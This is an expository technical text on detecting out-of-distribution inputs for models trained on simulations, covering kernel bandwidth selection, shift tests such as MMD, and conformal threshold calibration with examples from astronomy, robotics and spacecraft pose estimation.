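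For the six examples above, the groups merge at 0.1 (four times) and 1.8, so the original version selects 0.1. A single anomaly at 10 adds a merger at 8.9. The largest gap is then between 1.8 and 8.9, so the original version selects 1.8, which is too large for the detector to separate the two groups. The new version uses an upper quantile of the merger values, which a few anomalies among many points barely change. It also whitens the data with a covariance estimate that resists outliers.

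Hyndman and colleagues report that the new version performs better on diverse examples. Their theoretical argument concerns the density estimate, which converges to the true density if $h$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, but slowly enough that $nh^d$ still goes to infinity. They show that the old choice can violate this condition for data with heavy tails. Meeting the condition does not guarantee any level of recall at a given number of examples. Their problem also differs slightly from the one a simulation-trained model faces, because their anomalies are already in the data used to estimate the density. Robust scaling still helps if the simulator sometimes produces failed or extreme examples.

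In *Amortized Bandwidth Learning for Kernel Density Estimation Under Logarithmic Score*, Liang and Du (2026) train a small neural network to choose the bandwidth $h$ from a sample's size, mean, standard deviation, skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis (tail weight). The network learns from many artificial samples, drawn from known densities, to choose bandwidths that give new values high log-density. It beat Silverman's rule, a plug-in method and least-squares cross-validation, most clearly on small samples. In a small sample, a few values that lie close together by chance can make the classical methods choose far too small a bandwidth.

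So far the method handles only one feature, so in OOD detection it would most naturally be used for channel-wise KDE. Its advantage there is probably small, since simulations usually supply thousands of examples per channel. Liang and Du also restrict training to a bounded interval, because rare extreme values would otherwise push the network towards oversmoothing. This is sensible for density estimation, but in OOD detection it is most important to rank the values outside that interval.

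### Checking how much the bandwidth matters

Since no rule optimises detection of unknown outliers, users should find out how much their results depend on the choice. The check needs no labels and takes little work:

1. Start with the bandwidth $h$ from any reasonable rule, and also try $h/4$, $h/2$, $2h$ and $4h$.
2. For each bandwidth, recompute the scores of the real inputs and of simulations kept out of the density estimate. Reset the threshold so that it flags the same share of those simulations every time.
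3. Count the flagged real inputs, and compare them with those flagged at the original bandwidth. Report how many flags disappear and how many are new.

Changing the bandwidth changes the scores, so the threshold has to change too. In the example with 150 features, halving the bandwidth lowers a typical score from about −245 to about −465, and the old threshold would flag practically every input.

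Counting the inputs whose flags change between bandwidths is more informative than comparing the total number flagged. In the earlier example, the two equally common kinds of simulated star are centred on −5 and +5 with a standard deviation of 1. Among 10,000 real stars, 9,900 follow the simulations, 50 lie at 0 and 50 at 9. With many training examples and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector flags about 199 stars whether the bandwidth is 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2, made up of the 100 unfamiliar stars and about 99 ordinary ones.

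Raising the bandwidth to 4 moves the detector from its small-bandwidth limit towards its large-bandwidth limit. The total number of flags falls by 50, to 149, but about 150 stars change status. The 50 stars at 0 now pass, as do about 50 ordinary stars on the inner sides of the two groups, while another 50 ordinary stars on the outer sides are newly flagged.

If few flags change between $h/2$ and $2h$, tuning the bandwidth further is unlikely to be worth the effort, although stable flags can still be wrong. If many change, the affected inputs are worth examining, first to see whether they lie in a gap between groups or beyond the edge of the data. A published catalogue can list the scores at two or three bandwidths so users can see which flags depend on the choice.

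## Checking the real data as a whole

A useful step before flagging individual inputs is to check whether the real inputs as a group follow the same distribution as the simulated ones. If an effect missing from the simulator shifts every real input, the density scores mostly reflect that shift and are little help in identifying unusual real inputs.

Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across simulated stars, and a detector flags values beyond ±1.96, which covers 5% of the simulated stars. A calibration error raises the feature by 3 for every real star. The detector now flags 85% of the real stars, including the most ordinary ones. An unusual star, 3 standard deviations below the real average, lands at 0, where the simulated density is highest, so the detector rates it as the most typical.

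If the error is only 0.5, the detector flags 7.9% of the real stars, nearly all from the ordinary upper tail, and no single star looks unusual on its own. But the average of 100 real stars has a standard error of 0.1, so it lies five standard errors from the simulated average. With plenty of simulations and a 5% false-alarm rate, comparing averages needs about $7.85/\delta^2$ real inputs to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations. A shift of 0.5 takes about 31 inputs, and a shift of 0.1 takes about 785.

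### Comparing the two sets of scores

The simplest check uses the density scores themselves:

1. Compute the scores of simulations kept out of the density estimate, and of the real inputs.
2. For each real input, find the share of the held-out simulations with a lower score. If there is no gap, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. Plot them as a histogram. A spike at the low end of an otherwise flat histogram suggests a few unusual inputs, while a slope across the whole histogram suggests a general shift.

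The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test turns this comparison into a number, the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \sup_s \left| F_{\text{sim}}(s) - F_{\text{real}}(s) \right|.$$

With $n$ simulated and $m$ real inputs, a value above about $1.36\sqrt{1/n + 1/m}$ is significant at the 5% level.

Both tails of the score distribution matter, because real data can also look too typical. Suppose there are 150 whitened features, and the real data have 5% less spread than the simulations in every direction. A detector set to flag 5% of simulated inputs then flags only 0.5% of real ones, which looks reassuring. But the average real score is 7.3 higher than the simulated average, a difference of 2.7 standard errors with only ten real inputs.

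Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a test for this situation, after finding that density models can give unfamiliar data sets higher densities than their own training data. In the form given by *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024), a group of $N$ inputs is typical if

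$$\left| -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat p(x_i) - H \right| \le \epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the training data. In practice, the average negative score of held-out simulations can stand in for $H$, and repeated groups of $N$ simulations show how large $\epsilon$ should be.

Scores discard the direction of a shift, so it helps to compare the features too. In the example with a shift of 0.5, $D$ is 0.058 for the scores and 0.197 for the feature. The shift becomes significant at about 550 real inputs when testing the scores and at about 47 when testing the feature. With $K$ features, one can test each separately and require significance at $0.05/K$.

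Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, found that such separate tests did about as well as a joint test of all features. They altered sets of digit and object images, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. A classifier's output probabilities were the best features overall. The table shows how often the separate tests on those features detected the change.

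| Change | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Any size, affecting 10% of images | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| Any size, affecting all images | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Rabanser and colleagues found it hard to detect changes to a tenth of the images, and they suggest that detecting outliers one by one may work better in that case. Testing the whole sample therefore doesn't replace flagging individual inputs.

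Even with more data, the choice of features limits which shifts a test can detect. In *MAGDiff* (2023), a test on a digit classifier's output probabilities could not detect a weak shift even with the largest sample, while a test on features from the network's internal activations began to detect it with about 100 images.

A statistically significant difference can be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found one between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but it did not hurt the classifier. With 80,000 real inputs, even a shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation is usually significant, and hardly any simulator is that accurate. The size of the difference is therefore more useful than its significance.

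To find out what differs, one can train a second classifier to separate real from simulated inputs. If it does better than chance on held-out examples, the two groups differ, and the inputs it most confidently labels as real show how. This method revealed the leaning sixes, but it did poorly with 100 images or fewer.

Sometimes a measurable quantity gives a more direct check. *Probabilistic redshift estimation of undetected galaxies from multi-band background light maps* (2026) trains a network to predict the image's noise level along with the galaxy properties. Users can measure the noise in real images and compare it with the prediction. In tests with the wrong noise level, the mismatch in noise was much more visible than the errors in the galaxy properties.

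The mix of inputs also affects all of these comparisons. A simulator may draw temperatures evenly between 4,000 and 40,000 K while most stars in a survey are near 6,000 K. The simulated and real spectra then differ as groups even if every simulated spectrum is perfect. To test the simulator itself, one should first select or weight simulations so that their mix resembles the survey's. Eisert and colleagues did something similar by comparing each galaxy simulation with a matched set of real galaxies.

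### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features jointly, so it can detect unusual combinations that separate tests miss. It uses a kernel $k(a,b)$ that measures how similar two feature vectors are, for instance $e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/(2h^2)}$. If $z$ and $z'$ are simulated inputs and $y$ and $y'$ real ones, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,y)].$$

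The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last is twice the average similarity between groups. If the groups have the same distribution, the three terms cancel. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only in that case.

With the Gaussian kernel above, the sample estimate of MMD² is proportional to the integrated squared difference between two KDEs, one for each group, both with bandwidth $h/\sqrt{2}$. Dense regions dominate this integral, so a few inputs far from the rest barely affect it.

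With a single real input $y$ and $M$ simulations, the estimate becomes

$$\text{MMD}^2 = 1 + C - \frac{2}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} k(y, z_i),$$

where $C$ is the same for every $y$. The sum is a KDE at $y$ without its normalising constant. For one input, then, a high MMD simply means a low density.

Chance also produces a positive MMD in small samples. When there is no gap, MMD² for one standardised feature and $h = 1$ averages about $0.42/N$, where $N$ is the number of real inputs. A shift of half a standard deviation adds 0.047, so with nine real inputs chance contributes about as much as the shift. Any threshold must therefore be calibrated for the number of real inputs.

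### Testing the summaries of an inference network

Schmitt and colleagues apply MMD to networks for simulation-based inference. These often combine a summary network, which compresses the data to a few numbers, with an inference network, which estimates the parameters from those numbers. They train the two together and penalize the MMD between the simulated summaries and a standard Gaussian, which gives the summaries a simple distribution. The penalty doesn't hide a gap between simulated and real data, because the training uses no real data.

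The test then has four steps:

1. Pass a large number of fresh simulations through the summary network.
2. Draw many further groups of $N$ simulations, where $N$ is the number of real data sets, and compute the MMD between each group and the summaries from step 1.
3. Take the 95th percentile of these values as the critical value.
4. Compute the MMD for the real data sets, and conclude that the simulator is misspecified if it exceeds the critical value.

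Here a wrong prior counts as misspecification too, since a network learns little about regions that the prior rarely covers.

When the networks estimated two means from 100 measurements, the test missed a wrong measurement spread with two learned summaries but detected it with four. A wrong spread is hard to detect from the averages of the 100 measurements because it barely changes their variance. Across simulated data sets, each average has variance $1 + \tau/100$, where the 1 comes from the prior and $\tau$ is the variance of one measurement. Raising $\tau$ from 1 to 4 therefore changes the variance of the average only from 1.01 to 1.04. A network with four summaries has room to keep information about the spread as well. Both versions detected a wrong prior because it moves the averages themselves.

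A more realistic experiment used a model of reaction times with ten summaries. The researchers replaced 10% of the responses with fast guesses, slow responses or both, and compared the network's answers with those of a slower, more reliable method for the same model.

| Contamination | MMD of the summaries | Error of the network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Slow responses | 1.18 | 0.55 |
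| Fast and slow | 2.33 | 1.90 |
| Fast guesses | 2.68 | 2.66 |

Schmitt and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits gives less support to their conclusion that MMD can serve as a proxy for the error. The network learned to infer the writing style of the digits 0 to 4, and the test easily detected the digits 5 to 9. But MMD did not show how wrong the network's answers were. Among the new digits, the 9 had the highest MMD (5.7) and the lowest error (0.75), while the 7 had an MMD of 3.8 and the highest error (0.99). In addition, the error in the reaction-time experiment measures only disagreement with the slower method, which uses the same wrong model and may itself be far from the truth.

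Another experiment used a model of the early COVID-19 pandemic in Germany. The researchers removed one part of the model at a time, generated data from the reduced version and measured how often the test detected the change.

| Missing part | 1 time series | 2 time series | 5 time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | About 100% |
| Reporting of cases | 78.9% | 80.4% | About 100% |
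| Infected people in the "carrier" stage | 63.1% | 69.0% | About 100% |

The figures for one time series are hard to reconcile with the reported MMD values, which are typically higher for missing case reporting than for missing interventions. Even if they are correct, they weaken the paper's main conclusion about the real data. The German case numbers from 1 March to 21 April 2020 passed the test, and the researchers concluded that the model was well specified. But these numbers form a single time series, and with only one series the test fails to detect a missing carrier stage 37% of the time.

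Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, object that MMD is noisy unless there are many real data sets, which epidemiologists seldom have. They also dislike training the check together with the inference network. They instead fit a normalising flow to the simulated data and compute the share of held-out simulations with a lower density than the real data set.

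This separates the check from the inference, but it does not solve the shortage of data. In a test with epidemics of ten time steps in a population of 100, the check did not reject the wrong models for most data sets. A model in which people can lose their immunity was rejected barely more often than expected by chance. Chatha and colleagues suggest that such a model is nearly indistinguishable from the true one when immunity fades slowly.

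If a data set contains many measurements, one can also check them against each other. In *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026) use MMD to compare the measurements with the distribution that their summary implies, and correct the summary only if the check detects a mismatch. In a test with 100 measurements, the error dropped suddenly as the outliers became larger, so moderate outliers did more damage than large ones. Khoo and colleagues attribute this to the check missing the smaller outliers.

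Flexible models are also harder to test. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that an MMD-based test gains power with more data but loses power when the model has many parameters to estimate. Presumably the extra parameters let the wrong model match the data.

### Galaxy simulations against real images

Zhou, Radev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Simulations and Observations*, compared six versions of galaxy simulations with images from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. They had 643,553 real images but only 16,278 simulated ones, so they used 70% of the real images to train an embedding network. The network compresses each 64-by-64-pixel image to 512 numbers, most of them zero, and learns to reconstruct the image from them.

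They then trained classifiers to identify which of the six simulations produced a simulated image. For a real image with class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_6$, the OOD score is a generalised entropy,

$$G(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{6} p_j^{\gamma}(1-p_j)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1.$$

The score is zero when the classifier is certain and highest when it gives all six simulations equal probability. A real image counted as OOD if it scored higher than 95% of the simulated test images, and 29%, 45% or 58% of the real images did, depending on the classifier.

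This score measures uncertainty about which simulation an image resembles, whereas a density score measures whether the image resembles any of them. In the earlier example with two classes centred at +1 and −1, an entropy score flags the input at 0 and passes the one at 10, while a density score does the reverse.

The same may have happened with the galaxies. Zhou and colleagues report that the classifier gave most of the discarded images a 40% to 60% probability of coming from one of two particular simulations. A galaxy that both simulations reproduce equally well would also get probabilities in that range. An image unlike all six simulations could still be kept if it was slightly closer to one of them than to the others.

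With $\gamma = 0.1$, the score also depends heavily on tiny probabilities. An image with 50% for each of two simulations and exactly zero for the rest scores 1.74, while an image with 99% for one simulation and 0.2% for each of the others scores 3.32 and so counts as much more doubtful. Classifiers differ in how often they return exact zeros, which may explain part of the range from 29% to 58%.

The result is still convincing as a check on the whole sample. If real and simulated images had the same distribution, about 5% of the real ones would exceed the threshold, whatever the score measured. But the excess doesn't show that the simulation's physics is wrong. The simulated galaxies are all at the same distance, while the real ones cover a wide range of distances and so differ in apparent size. The two samples also cover different ranges of galaxy mass. Zhou and colleagues mention both explanations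 and suggest simulating the full range of distances.

### Density as evidence that a robot policy will transfer

A whole-sample density score can also help choose between models. In *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021) trained 60 policies in simulation to grasp and lift a small cube using camera images. The policies came from 20 training configurations, which varied the textures, lighting and camera in different ways. Testing one policy on the real robot took over an hour, so the researchers wanted to rank the policies without testing them on the robot.

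For each policy, the researchers fitted a Gaussian mixture to the activations of one network layer under simulated training conditions. They passed the same 100 real observations through every policy and averaged the log-densities for each policy. The observations came from a scripted demonstration, so no trained policy had to run on the real robot. A second score measured each policy's performance over 2,000 simulated episodes. They rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 across the policies and multiplied them.

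To check the rankings, they tested every policy in 49 real grasps. Success rates ranged from 0% to 92% and averaged 30%. Varying the layer, the number of mixture components, the simulated test and the measure of success gave 225 rankings. The combined score agreed better with the real ranking than simulation alone did in 87% of them, and better than density alone did in 86%.

Multiplying the scores makes sense because each compensates for a weakness in the other. A policy that ignores the camera may have ordinary activations on real images but never find the cube, while one that excels in simulation may depend on textures that no real table has.

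Adding density helped more when the simulated test had less random variation in appearance. It improved agreement with the real ranking by 53% on average with no variation, but by only 5% with strong variation, since the simulation then already showed which policies could cope with unfamiliar images. Density from the image encoder or the first layer after it improved on simulation alone by 38% on average, compared with 11% for later layers. This fits the earlier point that later layers tend to lose information the task doesn't need.

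All 225 rankings share the same policies, robot and task, so the 87% is weaker evidence than it sounds. The result doesn't depend on one lucky setting, but it may not hold for another task.

Densities from different networks are also hard to compare. If one policy's activations are twice as large as another's in all of 512 features, its log-densities are lower by $512 \log 2 \approx 355$, even if the real images are equally typical for both. A fairer score would subtract the average log-density of that policy's own held-out simulations and divide by their spread. Rescaling across policies does not remove the offset, and it makes the result sensitive to extremes. If one policy scores −10,000 and the others between −100 and −120, the others all score above 0.99 after rescaling.

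Later work has mostly ranked policies by their behaviour in simulation. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) found that rewards in unfamiliar simulated conditions predicted real performance well, as did the image encoder's robustness and reconstruction error. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) instead estimates each policy's worst-case performance.

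Other researchers make the simulation resemble the real scene more closely. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) matched the simulated images to the real ones and ranked all policies correctly on all but one task. In *PolaRiS* (2025), policies' results in reconstructed scenes predicted their real rankings better than their errors in predicting recorded actions did. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, although the simulated rates were lower than the real ones.

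Density may still be useful despite these correlations. *DREAM* ranked three kinds of policy, which is easier than ranking 60 similar ones, and reconstructing a scene takes more work than collecting 100 images. But if a realistic simulation is available, testing the policies in it gives more direct evidence of whether they can do the task.

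## Setting the threshold

Density scores have no natural scale, so users have to set the threshold from the scores of inputs they already consider ordinary. A simulator can generate as many of these as needed, but a threshold that works for simulated inputs may not work for real ones.

### Scoring a calibration set

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Set some simulations aside as a calibration set before building the detector. Do not use them to train the features, compute the scaling constants, choose the bandwidth or estimate the density.
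2. Compute their density scores with the finished detector.
3. Choose a false-positive rate $\alpha$, such as 5%, and sort the $n$ calibration scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down.
4. Flag every real input that scores below the threshold.

With 999 calibration inputs and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is the 50th lowest score.

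Skipping step 1 and setting the threshold from the training examples' scores would flag too many new simulations, because a KDE places a bump on each training example, which then sits at the peak of its own bump. In the earlier detector with 150 features and 100,000 examples, that bump alone gives a score of $-126.6 - \log 100{,}000 \approx -138$. No training example can score lower, but a new simulation typically scores about −245, so the threshold would flag practically every new simulation. The error is small with 1,000 examples of a single Gaussian feature, where a threshold meant to flag 1% of new simulations flags about 1.1%. Nearest-neighbour distance has the same problem, because every training example is its own nearest neighbour.

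If simulations are too expensive to set aside, one can remove each example's own bump instead. Hyndman and colleagues do this with the formula

$$\hat p_{-i}(z_i) = \frac{n\,\hat p(z_i) - (2\pi h^2)^{-d/2}}{n-1}.$$

With many features, the subtraction fails on a computer because of rounding. In the 150-feature case, an example's own bump is about $10^{46}$ times as large as all the others together, and double precision keeps only 16 digits, so the result is zero. Leaving the example out of the sum from the start avoids this. But if a network that computes the features was trained on the same examples, its activations may look different on them than on new inputs, and leaving an example out of the sum does not correct for that.

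Near-copies of training images can also end up in the calibration set. Eisert and colleagues have four images of each simulated galaxy from different angles, and the same galaxy appears again at later times in the simulation. They therefore keep a galaxy, its progenitors and its descendants in the same subset. Otherwise the calibration images would have close relatives among the training images and score too high, and the detector would flag too many new galaxies.

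### P-values and exchangeability

Instead of a yes or no, the detector can report how low a score is compared with the calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the p-value

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \le s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration scores at or below that of the input. If 11 of 999 calibration inputs score lower than a real one, its p-value is 0.012. Flagging every input with $p(x) \le \alpha$ gives the same flags as the four steps above, apart from ties.

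The false-positive rate of this rule is at most $\alpha$ if the new input and the calibration inputs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same simulator are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest $k$ with probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$.

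This argument holds for any density estimate. Even a detector that assigned random scores would have the right false-positive rate, but its recall would be no higher than that rate. Measuring the false-positive rate on simulations therefore does not reveal a bad bandwidth or a poor choice of features.

The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. Any particular set gives a threshold whose true false-positive rate is somewhat above or below $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 5\%$, the standard deviation of that rate is about 2.2 percentage points with 99 calibration inputs and 0.7 with 999. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) simulated a million calibration sets with a target rate of 10%. For sets of 100 inputs, more than 10 of the next 100 ordinary inputs fell beyond the threshold about 41% of the time. A stricter $k$ makes such overshoots less frequent. With 50 calibration inputs, using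 the second most extreme score instead of the fifth reduced their frequency from 40% to 5%.

Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, suggest having at least ten calibration inputs beyond the threshold, which gives a relative error of about 30% in the false-positive rate. That takes 200 calibration inputs for a rate of 5% and 10,000 for 0.1%. A simulator can usually produce that many, but a set of real inputs may be much smaller. For those cases they fit a curve to the tail. If $t(x) = -s(x)$ is the negative score and $u$ is the value that a share $\beta$ of the calibration inputs exceed, then for inputs beyond $u$

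$$p(x) \approx \beta\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{t(x)-u}{\omega}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

with a scale $\omega$ and a shape $\xi$ fitted to the calibration inputs beyond $u$. With 500 inputs and $\beta = 10\%$, fifty scores determine the curve, which then gives an estimate at 0.1%, where the rank alone could give none. Extreme-value theory supports this form for a wide range of score distributions, but the result is still an extrapolation.

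All p-values from one detector share a calibration set, so they tend to be too low or too high together. Fisher's method combines p-values by adding up their logarithms, which gives a single test of the real data as a whole, but it assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a Fisher test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time. They also derive a corrected critical value.

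### When the new inputs are real

Real inputs do not come from the simulator's distribution, so they are not exchangeable with simulated calibration inputs. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, measured the consequences for a network that estimates a spacecraft's pose (its position and orientation) from a camera image. Very few labelled images from orbit exist, so the network trained on renderings. The test images were photographs of a physical mock-up, 6,740 in diffuse light ("Lightbox") and 2,791 under a harsh lamp ("Sunlamp").

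They do not flag unfamiliar images but construct a set of poses that should contain the true one with probability $1-\alpha$. The rank argument is the same, though here a high score is bad. The network locates 11 known points on the spacecraft, and the score of an image is

$$s = \max_k\, p_k\,\lVert y_k - q_k\rVert,$$

where $q_k$ is the predicted position of point $k$, $y_k$ its true position and $p_k$ the network's confidence. The score is highest when the network is confidently wrong. The calibration images give a threshold $\tau$ that a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores stay below. For a new image, the method draws a disk of radius $\tau/p_k$ around each predicted point and accepts every pose that puts all 11 points inside their disks.

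On real images the network makes larger errors, and its confidence may not fall to match. The scores then shift upwards, and a threshold set on renderings is too small for them. The actual coverage, the share of real images whose pose set contains the true pose, is the probability that a real image's score stays below this threshold, and it has no guaranteed relation to $1-\alpha$. The disks still look plausible, so the problem is not visible in the output.

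Recalibrating on real images would require their true poses. Chenni and colleagues avoid this by using an image-translation network such as CycleGAN to give the synthetic calibration images the style of the real ones. Changing textures and lighting does not change the geometry, so the known poses remain correct. The table compares coverage on real images under the two kinds of calibration.

| Intended coverage | Lightbox, synthetic | Lightbox, translated | Sunlamp, synthetic | Sunlamp, translated |
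|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.4% | 93.6% | 66.0% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 92.8% | 10.6% | 91.3% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 92.1% | 1.5% | 87.9% |

At an intended coverage of 95%, calibration on synthetic data gave actual coverage above 96% in both kinds of light, so checking only that level would have revealed no problem. Translation also reduced the most dangerous cases, in which the method returns some poses but not the true one, from up to 43.5% of images to at most 3.3%.

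The remedy works more because it is cautious than because it is accurate. At an intended coverage of 70%, actual coverage was 92%. It would have been about 70% if translated and real images had the same score distribution, so the two distributions still differ considerably. Chenni and colleagues suggest that some points are harder to locate in the translations than in real photographs. In their example images, the disks at 90% had a typical radius of around 100 pixels, compared with 11 under synthetic calibration. The translation network had also trained on the test photographs, without their poses, which a real mission could not do in advance.

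A simpler network did much worse on the same photographs. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) calibrated regions to contain 90% of the rotation errors on synthetic images. The regions contained 21–38% of the errors in Lightbox and 9–15% in Sunlamp. Restoring 90% in Sunlamp would have required regions covering about 78% of all possible orientations, which would be useless for navigation.

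For a density detector, the failure produces false flags. But unlike calibrating the pose network, calibrating the detector requires no labels, so the user can use any set of real inputs they trust to be ordinary, without a translation step.

### Simulated or real calibration data

Whether to set the threshold on simulated or real inputs depends on what a flag should mean. A threshold set on simulations flags inputs that are unusual compared with the training data, including those that differ only because of a simulator error that affects all real inputs. A threshold set on real data doesn't flag inputs for that constant error alone, so the remaining flags mark inputs that are unusual even compared with other real inputs.

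We can see the effect of each choice in the earlier example, in which a calibration error raises a feature by 3 standard deviations for every real star. All thresholds below have a target false-positive rate of 5%.

| Density from | Threshold from | Ordinary real stars flagged | Real star 3 above the real mean | Real star 3 below the real mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations | Simulations | 85% | Flagged | Passes |
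| Simulations | Real stars | 5% | Flagged | Passes |
| Real stars | Real stars | 5% | Flagged | Flagged |

Recalibrating the threshold alone corrects the false-positive rate, but the detector still misses the star below the real mean because that star gets the highest possible score. Detecting that star requires estimating the density from real stars too, or subtracting the constant shift from the features first.

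The model's answers can still be wrong even if the detector flags few inputs after recalibration. The model still receives inputs shifted by 3 standard deviations, and its error may be the same for every star. It is therefore useful to keep both thresholds, the original to flag inputs far from the training data and the recalibrated one to detect changes in the instrument or the sky.

Calibration sets of real data are often small. *Diagnosing and narrowing the simulation-to-real gap in powder X-ray diffraction* (2026) found that error ranges calibrated on synthetic data were too narrow for measured spectra, and recalibrated them on 49 real structures. Coverage on separate real data then met or exceeded the target. With so few structures, the result depends a good deal on which ones are in the set.

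Real calibration inputs may also include OOD inputs. Suppose 2% of the calibration inputs are OOD and have the lowest scores. A threshold at the lowest 5% then flags only about 3% of in-distribution inputs, fewer than intended, and misses more OOD inputs. A threshold at the lowest 1% falls in the middle of the OOD scores, so the detector misses half of similar OOD inputs. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that contamination causes errors in the same direction whenever outliers tend to get more extreme scores than ordinary inputs. If outliers tend to get less extreme scores, contamination raises the false-positive rate instead.

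### A humanoid robot with either kind of calibration

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, built a monitor for humanoid robots that accepts both kinds of calibration data. It uses prediction likelihood, not feature density. A recurrent network, trained on simulated runs without faults, receives the robot's recent sensor readings 50 times a second and outputs a Gaussian for each sensor channel. The score $\ell_i$ of channel $i$ is the negative log-likelihood of the actual reading, so a high value is unusual. The monitor raises an alarm if

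$$\ell_i > m_i + 5\sigma_i \ \text{ for any channel } i, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \bar\ell > m + 3\sigma,$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average over channels, $m_i$ and $m$ are the highest values in the calibration data, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations there.

At this speed, a 5% quantile would stop the robot several times a second. Even the calibration maximum is too low. Three minutes of calibration give 9,000 readings, and if readings were exchangeable, each channel would exceed its calibration maximum about once on average in another three minutes of normal operation. The extra margin makes false alarms rarer but doesn't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate. A single glitch during calibration also permanently raises that channel's threshold.

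Setting the thresholds from a large simulated batch lets the monitor show how the real robot differs from the simulated one. If they come from a short, verified real run instead, the monitor treats constant differences in sensor noise or delay as normal. While setting up the robot, Munn and colleagues found that the control settings for its wrists were too weak. A threshold calibrated on runs with those settings would probably have treated them as normal.

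In simulation tests of RAPT, all detectors were set to raise an alarm in 0.5% of normal episodes. Together with a simple check on the range of each reading, RAPT detected an average of 72% of the disturbed episodes over four tasks, while the best competing method detected 38%. Calibration for the hardware test used three normal runs of one minute each. RAPT with the range check then detected 56 of 63 runs with disturbances such as pushes, extra payloads and motor failures, and raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs. Without the range check, it detected 54. The best competing method detected 18 and raised two false alarms.

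The difference in recall is large enough to be convincing for this robot. The false-positive rate is much less certain, since one alarm in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 32%. The false alarm came in a ten-minute run, and longer runs have more time to produce one.

### How far the cut moves the result

Many detectors build the calibration into the score. Eisert and colleagues, for example, score a galaxy image by dividing the distance to its eighth-nearest neighbour by the 95th percentile of that distance among the reference images. A threshold of 1 therefore gives a 5% false-positive rate on the reference images, which serve as the calibration set.

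Their earlier paper used a slightly different version. For each image, it divided the distance to the eighth-nearest neighbour in the other data set by the distance to the eighth-nearest neighbour in the image's own set. It then divided this ratio by the 95th percentile of the same ratio calculated between random halves of a single data set. With the real images as the reference, the share of simulated galaxies outside the real domain depended heavily on the threshold.

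| Simulation | Out of domain, cut at 1.0 | Out of domain, cut at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| TNG100 (larger volume) | 33% | 8% |
| TNG50 (finer detail) | 30% | 6% |

Depending on the threshold, one could report from the same scores that a third of the simulated galaxies are unrealistic or that over 90% are realistic. Raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.3 can admit images in much less dense regions, because density falls with the $d$-th power of distance, where $d$ is the number of independent ways the images vary around a given point. If $d$ is 10, a distance 1.3 times as long means about one-fourteenth the density.

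Eisert and colleagues considered the looser cut after looking at the images. Many real galaxies with scores between 1 and 1.5 closely resembled their nearest simulated counterparts, while those above 1.5 included clear mismatches, such as crowded fields and galaxies whose measured size was wrong. This may be partly because the score is divided by the distance within an image's own set, so a galaxy can score above 1 when its own set is unusually dense nearby, even if the other set has plenty of similar galaxies.

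Looking at inputs on both sides of a proposed cut is a sensible check, but the percentage of images above the cut also needs a baseline, which is the percentage expected if there were no gap between simulated and real data. At a cut of 1.0, the baseline is about 5%. At 1.3 it must be lower, and without knowing its value, one can't tell how much of the 8% of images still above the cut reflects the gap.

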